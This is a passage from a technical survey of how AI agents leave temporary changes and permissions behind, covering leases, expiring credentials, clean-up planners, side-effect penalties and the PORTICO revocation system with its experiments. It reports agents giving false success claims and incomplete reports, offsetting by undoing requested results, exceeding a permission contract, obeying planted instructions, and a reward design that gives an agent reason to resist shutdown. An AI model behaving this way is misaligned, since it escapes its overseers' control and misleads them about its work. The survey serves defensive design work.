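of their former number. For ten seconds that is 1 / 9.64, or about 10%. Checks had made up 30% of the server's traffic, so total traffic fell by 27%. A lease that never expired would have saved only a little more, since traffic with ten-second leases was just 4.5% above that level. A short lease therefore gave nearly all the benefit of a permanent one. On a slower network, where each exchange with the server took a tenth of a second, ten-second leases made responses 10.1% slower than permanent ones did, and 30-second leases made them 3.6% slower.

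Leases depend on reasonably accurate clocks. If the workstation's clock runs slow, it may keep using a copy after the lease has expired on the server's clock, so in Gray and Cheriton's design the workstation stops using the copy slightly early. Clock errors are less of a problem for permissions if the server that grants a permission also checks its expiry, because then only one clock matters.

### Cloud credentials and administrator roles that expire

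An ordinary access key to a cloud account, like the one stolen from Imperva, works until somebody deletes or disables it. Cloud providers also issue short-lived credentials with an expiry time. The provider refuses any request made after that time, so nobody has to remove the credential by hand. On AWS, a program that takes on a role gets a credential that lasts one hour by default and can be set as short as 15 minutes.

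Administrator roles can work similarly. Under a just-in-time scheme, an engineer is eligible for the role but doesn't normally hold it. When she needs it, she asks the system to activate it, gives a reason and sometimes waits for a colleague's approval. The system withdraws the role after a set time. If the service account in the example had received its role this way, it would have expired that afternoon without any action by the agent.

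A short-lived credential helps less if an intruder controls the machine that receives it, because the intruder can take the next one too. In Imperva's case, a stolen short-lived credential would have stopped working within hours of the server being shut down, but the server was still running.

A credential can expire while the changes made with it remain. For example, an agent might use a one-hour credential to open a database port. An hour later, the port is still open, and the agent can no longer edit the firewall to close it. Expiring access limits what an agent can do next, but each lasting change still needs its own expiry or a separate clean-up.

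Debug mode has no built-in expiry, since `DEBUG=true` is only a line in a file. Somebody has to build a timer that restores the old line, or deletes the new one if there was no old line, and then restarts the service if necessary. That timer should run outside the agent's program, because *Ring-0 by Default* found that the program's scheduled tasks may not run.

### How long the limit should be

A time limit on a permission can be too short to finish the work, or so long that the permission stays in place after the work is done. Invented figures for the administrator role show how to balance these two problems.

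Let the agent need the role for *m* = 20 minutes on average, with some jobs much longer than others. A common way to model this is to suppose that the chance of still needing the role after *L* minutes is

*q* = exp(−*L*/*m*)

If the limit is *L*, the agent needs a first renewal with probability *q*, a second with probability *q*², and so on. The average number of renewals is the sum of these probabilities, *q*/(1 − *q*). The total time granted averages *L*/(1 − *q*), and subtracting the 20 minutes of real use gives the unneeded time.

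Suppose also that somebody gains control of the service account at the rate used in the first section, 0.001 a day, and that the administrator role then adds 2,000 hours of repair work. Each minute the role stays in place unneeded adds about five seconds of expected repair work. A renewal takes 15 minutes if a person has to approve it and three seconds if a program does.

| Limit | Renewals per job | Unneeded time | Expected cost, person renews | Expected cost, program renews |
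|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5 | 2.6 min | 53 min | 0.4 min |
| 20 minutes | 0.58 | 12 min | 9.7 min | 1.0 min |
| 1 hour | 0.05 | 43 min | 4.4 min | 3.6 min |
| 2 hours | 0.002 | 100 min | 8.4 min | 8.4 min |
| 8 hours | Almost 0 | 460 min | 38 min | 38 min |

The best limit is about 50 minutes if a person approves renewals and about five minutes if a program does. The 72-hour limit from the Red Hat check would mean losing about six hours per job. If there is no limit and nobody notices the role for 90 days, the expected loss is about 172 hours.

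If attacks were ten times as frequent, the best limit with human approval would fall only to about 22 minutes, so a rough estimate of the danger is enough to choose a sensible limit. Almost any limit is far better than none. Short limits are also practical when renewals take little work, as they did on Gray and Cheriton's file servers.

However, the calculation treats every interruption as equally harmless. If the role expires while the repair script is updating a table, the script may fail with only some of the rows changed. Trofimov and Novikov found that agents often did harm when recovering from such partial failures. The script should therefore check the remaining time before starting a step it can't safely repeat, and renew the role first if necessary.

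If the program automatically renews the role for as long as the agent is running, an agent that needed the role for one early script will keep it for the rest of the run. Renewal should depend on whether the task still needs the role, which requires a way to detect that the need has ended. PORTICO, a system that withdraws permissions when a subtask ends, tries to provide one.

### Which duties an agent can take on

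Standards bodies have not yet settled how these rules apply to agents. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (renamed in October 2026 to remove "AI"), and plans one set of rules for single agents and another for groups of agents. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but the project's page had no draft for agents as of early December 2026. NIST also updated the main catalogue in August 2025 without changing the rules on accounts, configuration changes or remote maintenance.

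Time limits carry over to agents most directly. A cloud provider rejects an expired credential, and a router rolls back an unconfirmed change, whether the operator is a person or a program. Comparing inventories from before and after the task also works, because it doesn't rely on the agent's honesty or memory. A list of changes like the one penetration testers keep can work too, but the program that runs the agent should compile it from the agent's commands, because agents often leave things out of their reports.

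Other duties work only if the person responsible will still be there later and has something to lose by neglecting them. An engineer who closes a change request can expect a colleague to ask about it next month. An agent's run ends with its final message, so the agent can't be the named owner of a port that should be closed on Friday. The owner has to be a person, a team or a program that keeps running.

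Requiring a written justification for an extension, as a nuclear plant does, is also much less effective with AI agents. A person has to put effort into writing one and may face awkward questions from the plant manager, while a language model can produce a plausible reason in seconds, as many times as the system requires one. An organisation could allow an agent one extension and then require a person to decide on any more.

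A client also cannot punish an agent by ending its contract or warning others, as it could with a careless penetration tester. The client can revoke the agent's permissions, but whoever deployed the agent has to be responsible for any change it leaves in place.

The IAEA says that people who did not design or install a temporary modification should review it if it affects safety. A second copy of the model that made the change would technically satisfy this rule, but it might well overlook whatever the first copy overlooked, much as the two Helios pilots missed the same switch at three separate checks. A script that compares settings is less flexible but doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

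An agent that uses `commit confirmed` will probably confirm the change as soon as its test passes. If the test covers only the goal, any temporary settings in the same commit will become permanent too. To prevent this, the program that runs the agent could reserve the ability to confirm for itself and use it only after comparing the new configuration with the old one. If it found an unexplained open port, it could withhold confirmation, and the router would restore the old configuration when the time ran out.

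## Weld and Etzioni's planner that cleans up after itself

An agent could also plan its clean-up before it acts. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a planning program that does this. The paper's first example of what can go wrong is a construction robot told to fill a pothole, which repairs the road but leaves its steam roller on a busy highway, along with lumps of tar and spilled oil. The second is a software robot told to bring disk use below 90%, which does so by deleting irreplaceable files that had no backup.

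The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids robots from harming people, even under orders. Weld and Etzioni offered their design as an illustration of the problem and did not claim it was the right way to build agents.

### The two constraints

A classical planner takes a description of the starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with their requirements and effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the agent acts only once the sequence is complete. Nothing makes such a planner avoid effects that the goal doesn't mention, so Weld and Etzioni added two constraints.

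The first, dont-disturb(*C*), means that no action may make *C* false. Let *W*₀ be the starting state and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*th of *n* actions. Then for every *j* from 1 to *n*,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *Cθ*

The symbol ⊨ means "implies", and *θ* replaces any variables in *C* with specific things, such as one file. In the disk example, *C* could be "*f* has a backup on tape or *f* still exists". The software robot may then delete a file only after backing it up.

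The second constraint, restore(*C*), concerns only the final state, *W*ₙ. For a goal *G*, it requires that

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *Cθ* or *G* ⊨ ¬*Cθ*

The constraint restore(*C*) means that if *C* held at the start, it must hold at the end unless the goal requires *C* to be false. For example, under restore(compressed(*f*)), an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, but it must compress them again afterwards. If the user asked for one of the files in decompressed form, that file is exempt.

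Because *C* can contain variables, one constraint can cover many settings. The constraint restore(value(*s*, *v*)) would require every setting *s* that starts with value *v* to have that value again at the end. It would cover debug mode even if nobody had thought of it in advance, provided that the planner's description of the machine included debug mode.

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. An agent should refuse an order that it can carry out only by deleting valuable files, but it should obey one that unavoidably leaves a file decompressed. The formula for restore is stricter than this ranking, because it exempts a change from clean-up only if the goal logically rules out undoing it. Suppose the orders page can't work unless the service account keeps its administrator role. The goal "the orders page works" includes nothing about roles, so leaving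 the role in place violates restore. The goal still takes priority in practice, because the planner gives up on any clean-up it can't achieve.

### Why the starting state is the reference point

Both constraints refer to the state of the world when the agent received its task, so the agent doesn't have to clean up after anyone else. This also keeps the constraints from contradicting one another, since the starting state satisfies them all. Rules that demand fixed conditions can conflict, and no general procedure can detect every conflict.

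The disadvantage of restore is that an agent will preserve other people's leftover changes. If it finds debug mode on and turns it off for a speed test, restore requires it to turn debug mode back on. The *InfraBench* agents that failed to remove an old incident marker would have satisfied restore, because the marker was there from the start. Anyone who wants leftover changes removed has to include their removal in the goal.

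The agent also needs to record the starting state at the right moment. Codex destroyed a user's unsaved edits by returning files to an older version. An agent that restarts after a crash may record the state too late, since inspecting the machine again will include a port it opened before the crash.

Weld and Etzioni considered extending restore to messes that other people make. But the agent wouldn't know what those people were trying to do or when they had finished, and users would probably find its interventions "extremely annoying".

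### Planning in two phases

In the first phase, the planner finds a way to reach the goal. It obeys every dont-disturb constraint but ignores restore. The second phase adds the clean-up:

1. Go through the actions in the plan and compare each effect with each restore constraint.
2. If an effect breaks a constraint that held at the start, add a clean-up goal to make it true again.
3. Extend the plan to achieve the clean-up goals.
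4. Check the new actions in the same way, and add more clean-up goals if necessary.
5. If there is no way to achieve a clean-up goal, abandon it and try the next.

Step 4 matters because cleaning can make a new mess. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can either add a step to sweep the floor or change the plan to catch the crumbs.

The web-service example needs adjustment because a classical planner has complete information, including which column name is wrong, so it would never turn on debug mode to find out. Suppose instead that the job requires reading an error trace, which needs debug mode; inspecting the database, which needs the port; and running the repair script, which needs the role. The goal is for the query to use the column's new name.

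| Action in the first phase | Condition at the start | Clean-up goal | Clean-up action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on debug mode | Off | Debug mode off | Edit the settings file and stop the service |
| Open the port | Closed | Port closed | Delete the firewall rule |
| Grant the administrator role | Ordinary role | Ordinary role | Withdraw the administrator role |
| Correct the query | Old column name | None, because the goal requires the change | None |

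The service has to stop and start again before the edit to the settings file takes effect. It was running before the task began, so when the planner checks its clean-up actions, it finds that stopping the service violates another restore constraint. It adds a step to start the service, and the next check finds no more violations.

The order of the steps also matters if editing the settings file requires the administrator role. Weld and Etzioni's method suits a partial-order planner, which fixes the order of two steps only when one would interfere with the other. Such a planner can add the withdrawal of the role to its plan and later insert the edit before it. A language-model agent usually carries out each step as soon as it chooses it, so if it withdraws the role before editing the file, it has to get the role back.

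Planning the clean-up in advance would remove some of the causes listed in the first section. The plan contains the clean-up steps, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. But the agent has to store the plan where compaction can't affect it, and a crash halfway through could still leave the port open.

### A case where the method fails

Weld and Etzioni point out a flaw in their own method. Suppose either of two actions would reach the goal, but one makes a mess that nothing can clean up. The planner ignores tidiness in the first phase, so it may choose that action, and the second phase then fails. For example, an agent that needs more disk space for a repair could delete old logs or compress them, but only the compression is reversible.

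If clean-up fails, the planner could go back and try another way to reach the goal, but it might have to search through every possible way. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), instead defines the best plan as one that changes as few things as possible beyond what the goal specifies. That rule would favour compressing the logs over deleting them if the planner counted each deleted log as a change and treated compression as reversible before the end of the plan. The paper translates the problem into one that existing cost-minimising planners can solve, but finding the best plan is generally harder than finding any plan that works.

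A simple count also gives an open port and a stray file the same weight. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could give some changes more weight, but someone then has to decide how much each one matters.

Weld and Etzioni did not encounter their failure case in the examples they investigated, and they give two reasons why tidiness is often easy. First, most actions are reversible, partly because people design their surroundings that way, with undo commands in software and dishwashers in kitchens. Second, they conjecture that a partial-order planner can usually handle clean-up goals one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier progress. If both are true, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

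The first reason applies to most of the changes in the web-service example, since a single command reverses each setting. But the paper reports no experiment, and the argument depends on nobody else changing anything. If a colleague has started using the open port for a sales report, closing it will break the report.

Phone settings are also easy to reverse, yet the agents that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested often failed to restore them. In another of their cases, a user wanted to read small print on a map, and agents enlarged the text or inverted the colours across the whole phone. The Magnifier would have enlarged only the map and left nothing to restore, so an agent that considered clean-up when choosing its tools would have had a reason to prefer it.

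### When the leftover change is a security risk

Ranking the goal above restore is reasonable when the change left behind is a decompressed file, which wastes a little disk space, but less so when it is a database port open to the internet, which could do far more harm than a broken orders page.

Someone could instead protect the port with dont-disturb, so that the agent may never open it. But if the agent can't do the repair without the port, it must refuse the whole task, even though opening the port for 20 minutes might be acceptable. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) made such rules more practical in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* by developing ways for a planner to recognise early that it can no longer avoid a forbidden condition.

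A better constraint might be dont-disturb("the port is closed or accepts connections only from the agent's machine"). It has the same form as the rule about tape backups, and the planner can satisfy it by restricting the port before opening it. The repair can then proceed without exposing the database to strangers.

Another option is to add "the port is closed" to the goal if the port starts out closed. The agent may still open the port, but its plan succeeds only if the port is closed again at the end. A classical planner finishes planning before it acts, so if it had no way to close the port again, it would discover this before opening it. A language-model agent might discover this only after opening the port, so it should first check that it has the authority to delete the firewall rule that opens it.

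The administrator role is harder, because the service may turn out to need it. If it does, a strict rule would leave customers without an orders page to avoid a risk that might be small. Weld and Etzioni's ranking does not allow such trade-offs, and they left open whether a planner could handle them without computationally demanding expected-value calculations. A person should probably decide whether to keep the role, and the agent should report its removal as a clean-up goal it could not achieve.

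The restore constraint also doesn't account for how long a change lasts. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith discuss a shopper who leaves the house door open for the whole trip and locks it on returning. The final state is fine, but anyone could have walked in. They suggest measuring the difference from the starting state after every step and adding up those differences.

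Applied to the web service, this means counting the temporary changes in force after each step. Suppose the agent needs debug mode, the port and the role for one step each:

| Plan | Temporary changes in force after each of nine steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up at the end | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 15 |
| Clean up after each use | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 6 |

Both plans satisfy restore and have the same number of steps, but the second has less than half the exposure.

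### Penalties for side effects

Later research took up side effects in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

task reward − *β* × *d*

Here *d* measures how much worse the current state is than some baseline state, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Nobody has to list the forbidden side effects, because *d* depends on which states the agent can still reach.

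The reachability of a state is *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the smallest number of steps needed to get there. It is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. The penalty *d*, called relative reachability, is the loss of reachability compared with the baseline, averaged over all states. Gains in the reachability of some states don't cancel losses in others. Krakovna and colleagues set *γ* to 0.99 in one version of their experiments and to 1 in another.

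For example, a machine might have one port and one file. The agent can open or close the port in one step. It can also delete the file in one step but can't restore it. The baseline is the starting state, with the port closed and the file present.

| State to reach | From the baseline | After opening the port | After deleting the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port closed, file present | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
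| Port open, file present | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Port closed, file deleted | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 1 |
| Port open, file deleted | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Opening the port puts two states one step further away, for losses of 0.01 and 0.0099. The average over four states is

*d* = (1 − *γ*²)/4 ≈ 0.005

Deleting the file makes two states unreachable, for losses of 1 and 0.99, so

*d* = (1 + *γ*)/4 ≈ 0.50

The deleted file therefore earns a penalty 100 times as large. With *γ* = 1, the open port would earn no penalty at all.

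The result also holds for larger machines. If the agent can undo a change in one step, it can still reach any state by undoing the change first, which adds at most one step. Each state therefore loses at most 1 − *γ* of its reachability, so the average loss is at most 0.01, however many states there are. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, but a weighted average has the same limit.

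The penalty is small because it measures what the agent can still do, not what strangers can do while the port is open. If a stranger copies the customer table, the agent can never make the data private again. A penalty could include that loss only if the agent's model of the world contained the stranger.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a related penalty, attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, counting gains as well as losses. The administrator role lets the agent do more, but the penalty for it is also small if the agent could always have granted itself the role in one step, because already having the role saves only that step.

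### How the baseline affects clean-up

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people's changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can't return to the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so with this baseline and the relative reachability penalty, it took the sushi off the belt. On the company's server, a similar agent might undo a colleague's update.

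The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can lead an agent to undo the requested result. In another simulation, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. With *γ* = 0.99, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

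An agent that earned a single reward for fixing the orders page would have a similar incentive. If it had never acted, the query would still use the old column name, so the agent could reduce its penalty by putting the bug back as well as by closing the port.

With the stepwise baseline, the vase stayed off the belt, because each action counts once, when the agent takes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. But that also removes the reason to close the port. Once the port is open, doing nothing leaves it open, so the baseline is now a state with the port open. Closing it is then a new change, which adds another penalty of 0.005 in the small machine above.

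| Baseline | Effect of closing the port | Effect of putting the bug back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Lowers the penalty | Lowers the penalty |
| Inaction | Lowers the penalty | Lowers the penalty |
| Stepwise inaction | Adds a small penalty | Adds a small penalty |

The user wants the agent to close the port and keep the fix, and none of the three baselines encourages both.

Even where closing the port lowers the penalty, the reduction may be too small to make the agent do it. Suppose that the agent loses 1 point for every action and that *β* is 30. It then loses about 0.15 points for each step the port stays open, so closing the port raises its score only if at least seven steps remain. If the run ends as soon as the tests pass, the agent gains nothing by closing the port afterwards.

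Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later argued against the stepwise baseline with an example like Klassen and McIlraith's. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close it. The same problem arises when an agent opens a port that a stranger on the internet could exploit if it stays open.

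They recommend combining the inaction baseline with a reward for every step at which the task is complete. An agent that earns points for as long as the orders page works would stop earning them if it put the bug back. Given the limit above, a reward of more than 0.01 × *β* points a step would always outweigh the penalty the agent could avoid by doing so, but the agent would still have a reason to close the port.

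Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to protect the result may also lead the agent to ignore harm that comes with that result. Some tasks have no clear moment of completion. An agent that keeps earning points after finishing also has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved.

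They themselves suggest mapping what causes what, forbidding the agent to undo the consequences of reaching the goal, and letting it undo everything else. That works for the vase, which stays intact because the agent took it off the belt. It works less well for the web service if the goal is "the orders page works", because the corrected query and the administrator role both helped to cause the working page, rather than being consequences of it. The page still needs the query but not the role, and the agent can find that out by withdrawing the role and running the tests again.

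The timing of clean-up matters as well. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, warns that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people may have made decisions based on them, but it is more favourable to undoing recent changes. This is another reason to close the port before the run ends, while a colleague's sales report is less likely to depend on it.

### Learning to undo

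In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained agents to reverse their own actions. They wanted to save labour, because a robot learning by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. They trained two policies, or ways of choosing actions, together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return to the starting state.

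The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy. Before each action, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover from that action. If resetting earns 1 point for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, a person has to intervene.

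In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve. In a simulation of pushing a puck, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another simulation, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned a higher reward.

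But the reset policy returns everything to the starting state, including the result of the task. This is useful in training because it puts the puck back where it began so the agent can practise again. On the web service, the same policy would undo the bug fix.

The check before each action would transfer better. Suppose the agent is about to open the port, but its permission to edit the firewall will expire in two minutes. If it has only a 30% chance of closing the port in time, a threshold of 0.4 would block it from opening the port. That chance is hard to estimate well. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until they have been in that state or a similar one, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a company's server. The researchers also treat all failed resets as equally bad.

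*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues the work on these penalties by extending attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring an action. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use, with a guaranteed limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. For language-model agents, though, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on reversibility has mostly focused on evaluation, and much less on training.

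## PORTICO, which withdraws permissions when a subtask ends

Planning and penalties rely on the agent to undo what it did, but the software that issues a permission can take it back without the agent's help. A time limit is a crude way to do this, since a token can still be valid after the task is complete, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. PORTICO withdraws a permission at closure, when an observed event shows that the agent no longer needs it. Developers often give a coding agent broad access for a whole task, although it may need a particular file for only one step. Santos-Grueiro calls a temporary permission *lingering authority* if the agent can still use it after the subtask that justified it has ended.

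### What closure leaves in place

PORTICO withdraws an agent's permissions when a subtask ends, but it does not restore settings the agent has already changed. Withdrawing a permission only affects what the agent can do next.

Withdrawing a permission, like letting a credential expire, does not undo changes the agent made with it, such as opening a port or turning on debug mode. In the web-service example, PORTICO would remove the administrator role when the subtask ended if it had lent that role to the agent. But the agent assigned the role to the service account, which changed the cloud provider's records, and PORTICO would not undo that change.

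The agent also needs permission to clean up, so whoever sets the rules would have to let it keep its firewall access until PORTICO had checked that the port was closed.

In its favour, withdrawing a permission can't delete anyone's photographs. The worst mistake is to withdraw it too soon and block useful work.

Some actions escape revocation because they are already under way. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but doesn't recall data the agent has already passed on. Revoking the agent's credential also doesn't cancel a request that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials derived from the revoked one can also survive revocation. In three of their test runs, a scheduled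 action still took effect after the controller had cancelled a task or retired its authorization. The action failed in two runs where the service responsible for it also refused anything under the old authorization.

### The timeout task, step by step

PORTICO enforces a *contract*, a file written before the task begins. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end a request, and what it may never touch.

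Santos-Grueiro's main example is a small programming job. The agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from one file, `src/api.py`, to another, `src/serialization.py`. The run goes as follows:

1. PORTICO gives the agent `src/api.py`, the test file for it, and a command that runs those tests.
2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids that file.
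3. The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO grants it and issues handles, which are codes such as `g0001:r1` that the agent must use to reach the file.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through its handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO withdraws the grant, and the handles disappear from the options it shows the agent.
6. The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.
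7. The agent tries the packaging notes again, and PORTICO refuses again.

The edit from step 4 stays in the file, as it should, because it is part of the requested result.

Each handle works for only one task, one grant, one file and one kind of action. The agent may still have the file's name in its context after step 5, but it can't open the file with the name alone. Closure therefore works the same way whether the agent remembers the grant or has lost it in a compaction.

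Before each action, PORTICO checks a condition that, slightly simplified, looks like this for a permission *α* at turn *t*:

allowed(*α*, *t*) = not banned(*α*) ∧ fits phase(*α*, *t*) ∧ (initial(*α*) ∨ live(*α*, *t*))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The packaging notes fail the first test because the contract bans them. The serialization file was not among the initial permissions, so the agent can access it only through a live grant. If PORTICO closes that grant at turn *c*, live(*α*, *t*) is false for every *t* ≥ *c*. The agent can then regain access only through a new grant with new handles, which PORTICO allows only after a fresh event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase.

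PORTICO handles one request at a time. In a system that handled several at once, a write could pass the check just before closure and take effect just after it, so the system would have to check the handle again immediately before the write.

### Why the agent's own word doesn't count

An agent that writes "subgoal complete" has no effect on its grants. PORTICO acts only on events that come from a source it trusts:

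| Event | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | A process that PORTICO started | Can close a grant |
| The work moves to a new subtask or phase | The program that runs the agent | Can close a grant |
| A person approves or revokes access | An authenticated interface | Can open or close a grant |
| The agent requests access | The model | Selects a rule already in the contract |
| The agent explains why it needs access | The model | None |
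| The agent states that it has finished | The model | None |

One reason is that the model's text may be wrong, like the false claims of success that Advani counted. Another is that an attacker can influence the text by planting instructions in a file or web page the agent reads. If grants lasted until the agent declared itself finished, an agent could keep a grant indefinitely by never saying it was done.

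If an agent can give up a permission early, an attacker could sabotage its task by planting an instruction to give up access it still needs. More importantly, closure shouldn't wait for the agent to ask for it.

PORTICO takes passing tests as evidence that the agent no longer needs a file. This signal can also be wrong, because the agent may still have a related edit to make.

### Testing closure by itself

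Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of closure by comparing PORTICO with a copy that never revokes anything. Both versions started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same turns. The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B.

The agent ran 10 times with PORTICO and 10 times with a version that lacked revocation. In every run, it finished the task and stayed within the contract, then tried to reread a file after the grant had closed. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts, and the other version allowed all 10.

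A second test used six scripted sequences, with no model choosing the actions. Each sequence obtained a permission to write, used it once, and then tried to write through the old handle after the subtask ended. PORTICO carried out none of the six forbidden writes, while the other version carried out all six. Santos-Grueiro scored this test against a separate file that PORTICO didn't read. The results were the same in six runs, covering files, Git data and network access, where Qwen3-Coder used a permission properly and then received a planted instruction to reuse it.

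These results are clear-cut because the design of the experiments largely determines them. A system that never revokes permissions will accept an old one, so the tests confirm that PORTICO's revocation works as designed. They don't measure how often an agent would reuse an old permission in ordinary work, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present them as estimates of that rate.

PORTICO also hides closed handles from the agent, but it is less clear that this helps. Santos-Grueiro tested a version that showed the agent a much wider range of possible actions but enforced the same rules. Neither version let a forbidden action through, because both check each action at the moment of use. In one set of 20 runs, the agent proposed 84 forbidden actions with the wider view and 67 with PORTICO's narrower one. In another set of eight tasks, it proposed more with PORTICO's view (48) than with the wider one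 (39).

### The cost in unfinished work

The larger experiments compared PORTICO with ordinary ways of limiting an agent. They used 68 small hand-built tasks in three groups, and the agent attempted each task five times under each condition. One condition was a reduced version of PORTICO that enforced the initial permissions and never granted more.

| Measure | Full access | Fixed list of allowed tools | Sandbox | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO |
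|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations when forbidden actions were within easy reach | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Violations when hostile or misleading text surrounded the task | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding tasks completed, including some that needed extra files | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |

The zero violation scores deserve somewhat less weight because the contract that PORTICO enforced also defined what counted as a violation. PORTICO would score zero whenever its software worked correctly, even if the contract was poor. The completion rates are more informative. Without grants, the agent was safe but finished only about a fifth of the coding tasks. Granting permissions on request recovered most of the lost work.

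A smaller test used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on three tasks each. With full access, all three models completed every task, but GPT-5.5 went outside the contract in two of its three runs. Under PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude still completed all three tasks, Gemini completed one, and no model went outside the contract. The version without revocation had the same results, so this test provides no evidence that closure helps. It does suggest that stronger models can work with handles, although Gemini had trouble.

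Santos-Grueiro also ran 14 tasks on copies of real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Qwen3-Coder completed all 14 without a violation under PORTICO and under each of the other five conditions. The test therefore shows that grants and closure can work on real code, but not that PORTICO prevents violations, since none occurred even with full access.

A further set of runs on these projects covered 42 combinations of task and model setup. PORTICO succeeded in 31 and the version without revocation in all 42, so closure prevented about a quarter of the successes. According to Santos-Grueiro, some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for a new grant. An unfinished task is easier to notice than a permission that is no longer needed, but a company that lost a quarter of its agents' work would be tempted to turn closure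 off.

### Who writes the contract

PORTICO depends on a correct contract. Santos-Grueiro tested this by altering the contract for the timeout task. Without the rule for `src/serialization.py`, the agent couldn't finish. When the contract made that file available from the start, the agent needed no grant, so PORTICO had none to close. When the contract wrongly listed the packaging notes as available on request, PORTICO allowed the forbidden read.

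Writing a contract takes work, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes or whether two people would write the same one. Templates may help. Eight covered the project's 70 contracts and reproduced the structure of 35 of the 36 contracts held back for testing. But those contracts all came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how well the templates would fit another company's work.

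The timeout task is also unusually easy to describe in advance. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a broken orders page doesn't yet know that the fault is in a database query, or that the agent will need a port to find it. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a general difficulty, because an agent may discover what it needs only after it sees intermediate results. A contract could let the agent read broadly at first but require it to request permission for each change, and a person could decide the requests that nobody foresaw.

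PORTICO controls only the actions that pass through it. It refuses shell commands it can't classify, or asks a person to approve them. If an agent has another route to the network or the disk, PORTICO doesn't close that route when the subtask ends.

### Approvals that outlast the task

Many coding agents ask the user before running a command and offer to remember the answer. The user agrees with one task in mind, but the stored approval may also apply to later tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, call this leftover permission *residual authority*. They examined the source code of eight coding agents and found that four turn an approval into a rule that later tasks can reuse.

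For those four, they measured how quickly the stored approvals add up. They took actions that would normally need approval and counted how many would run without asking after 64 earlier, harmless tasks:

| Agent | What it stores | Actions that no longer need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The beginning of the command | 12% |
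| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

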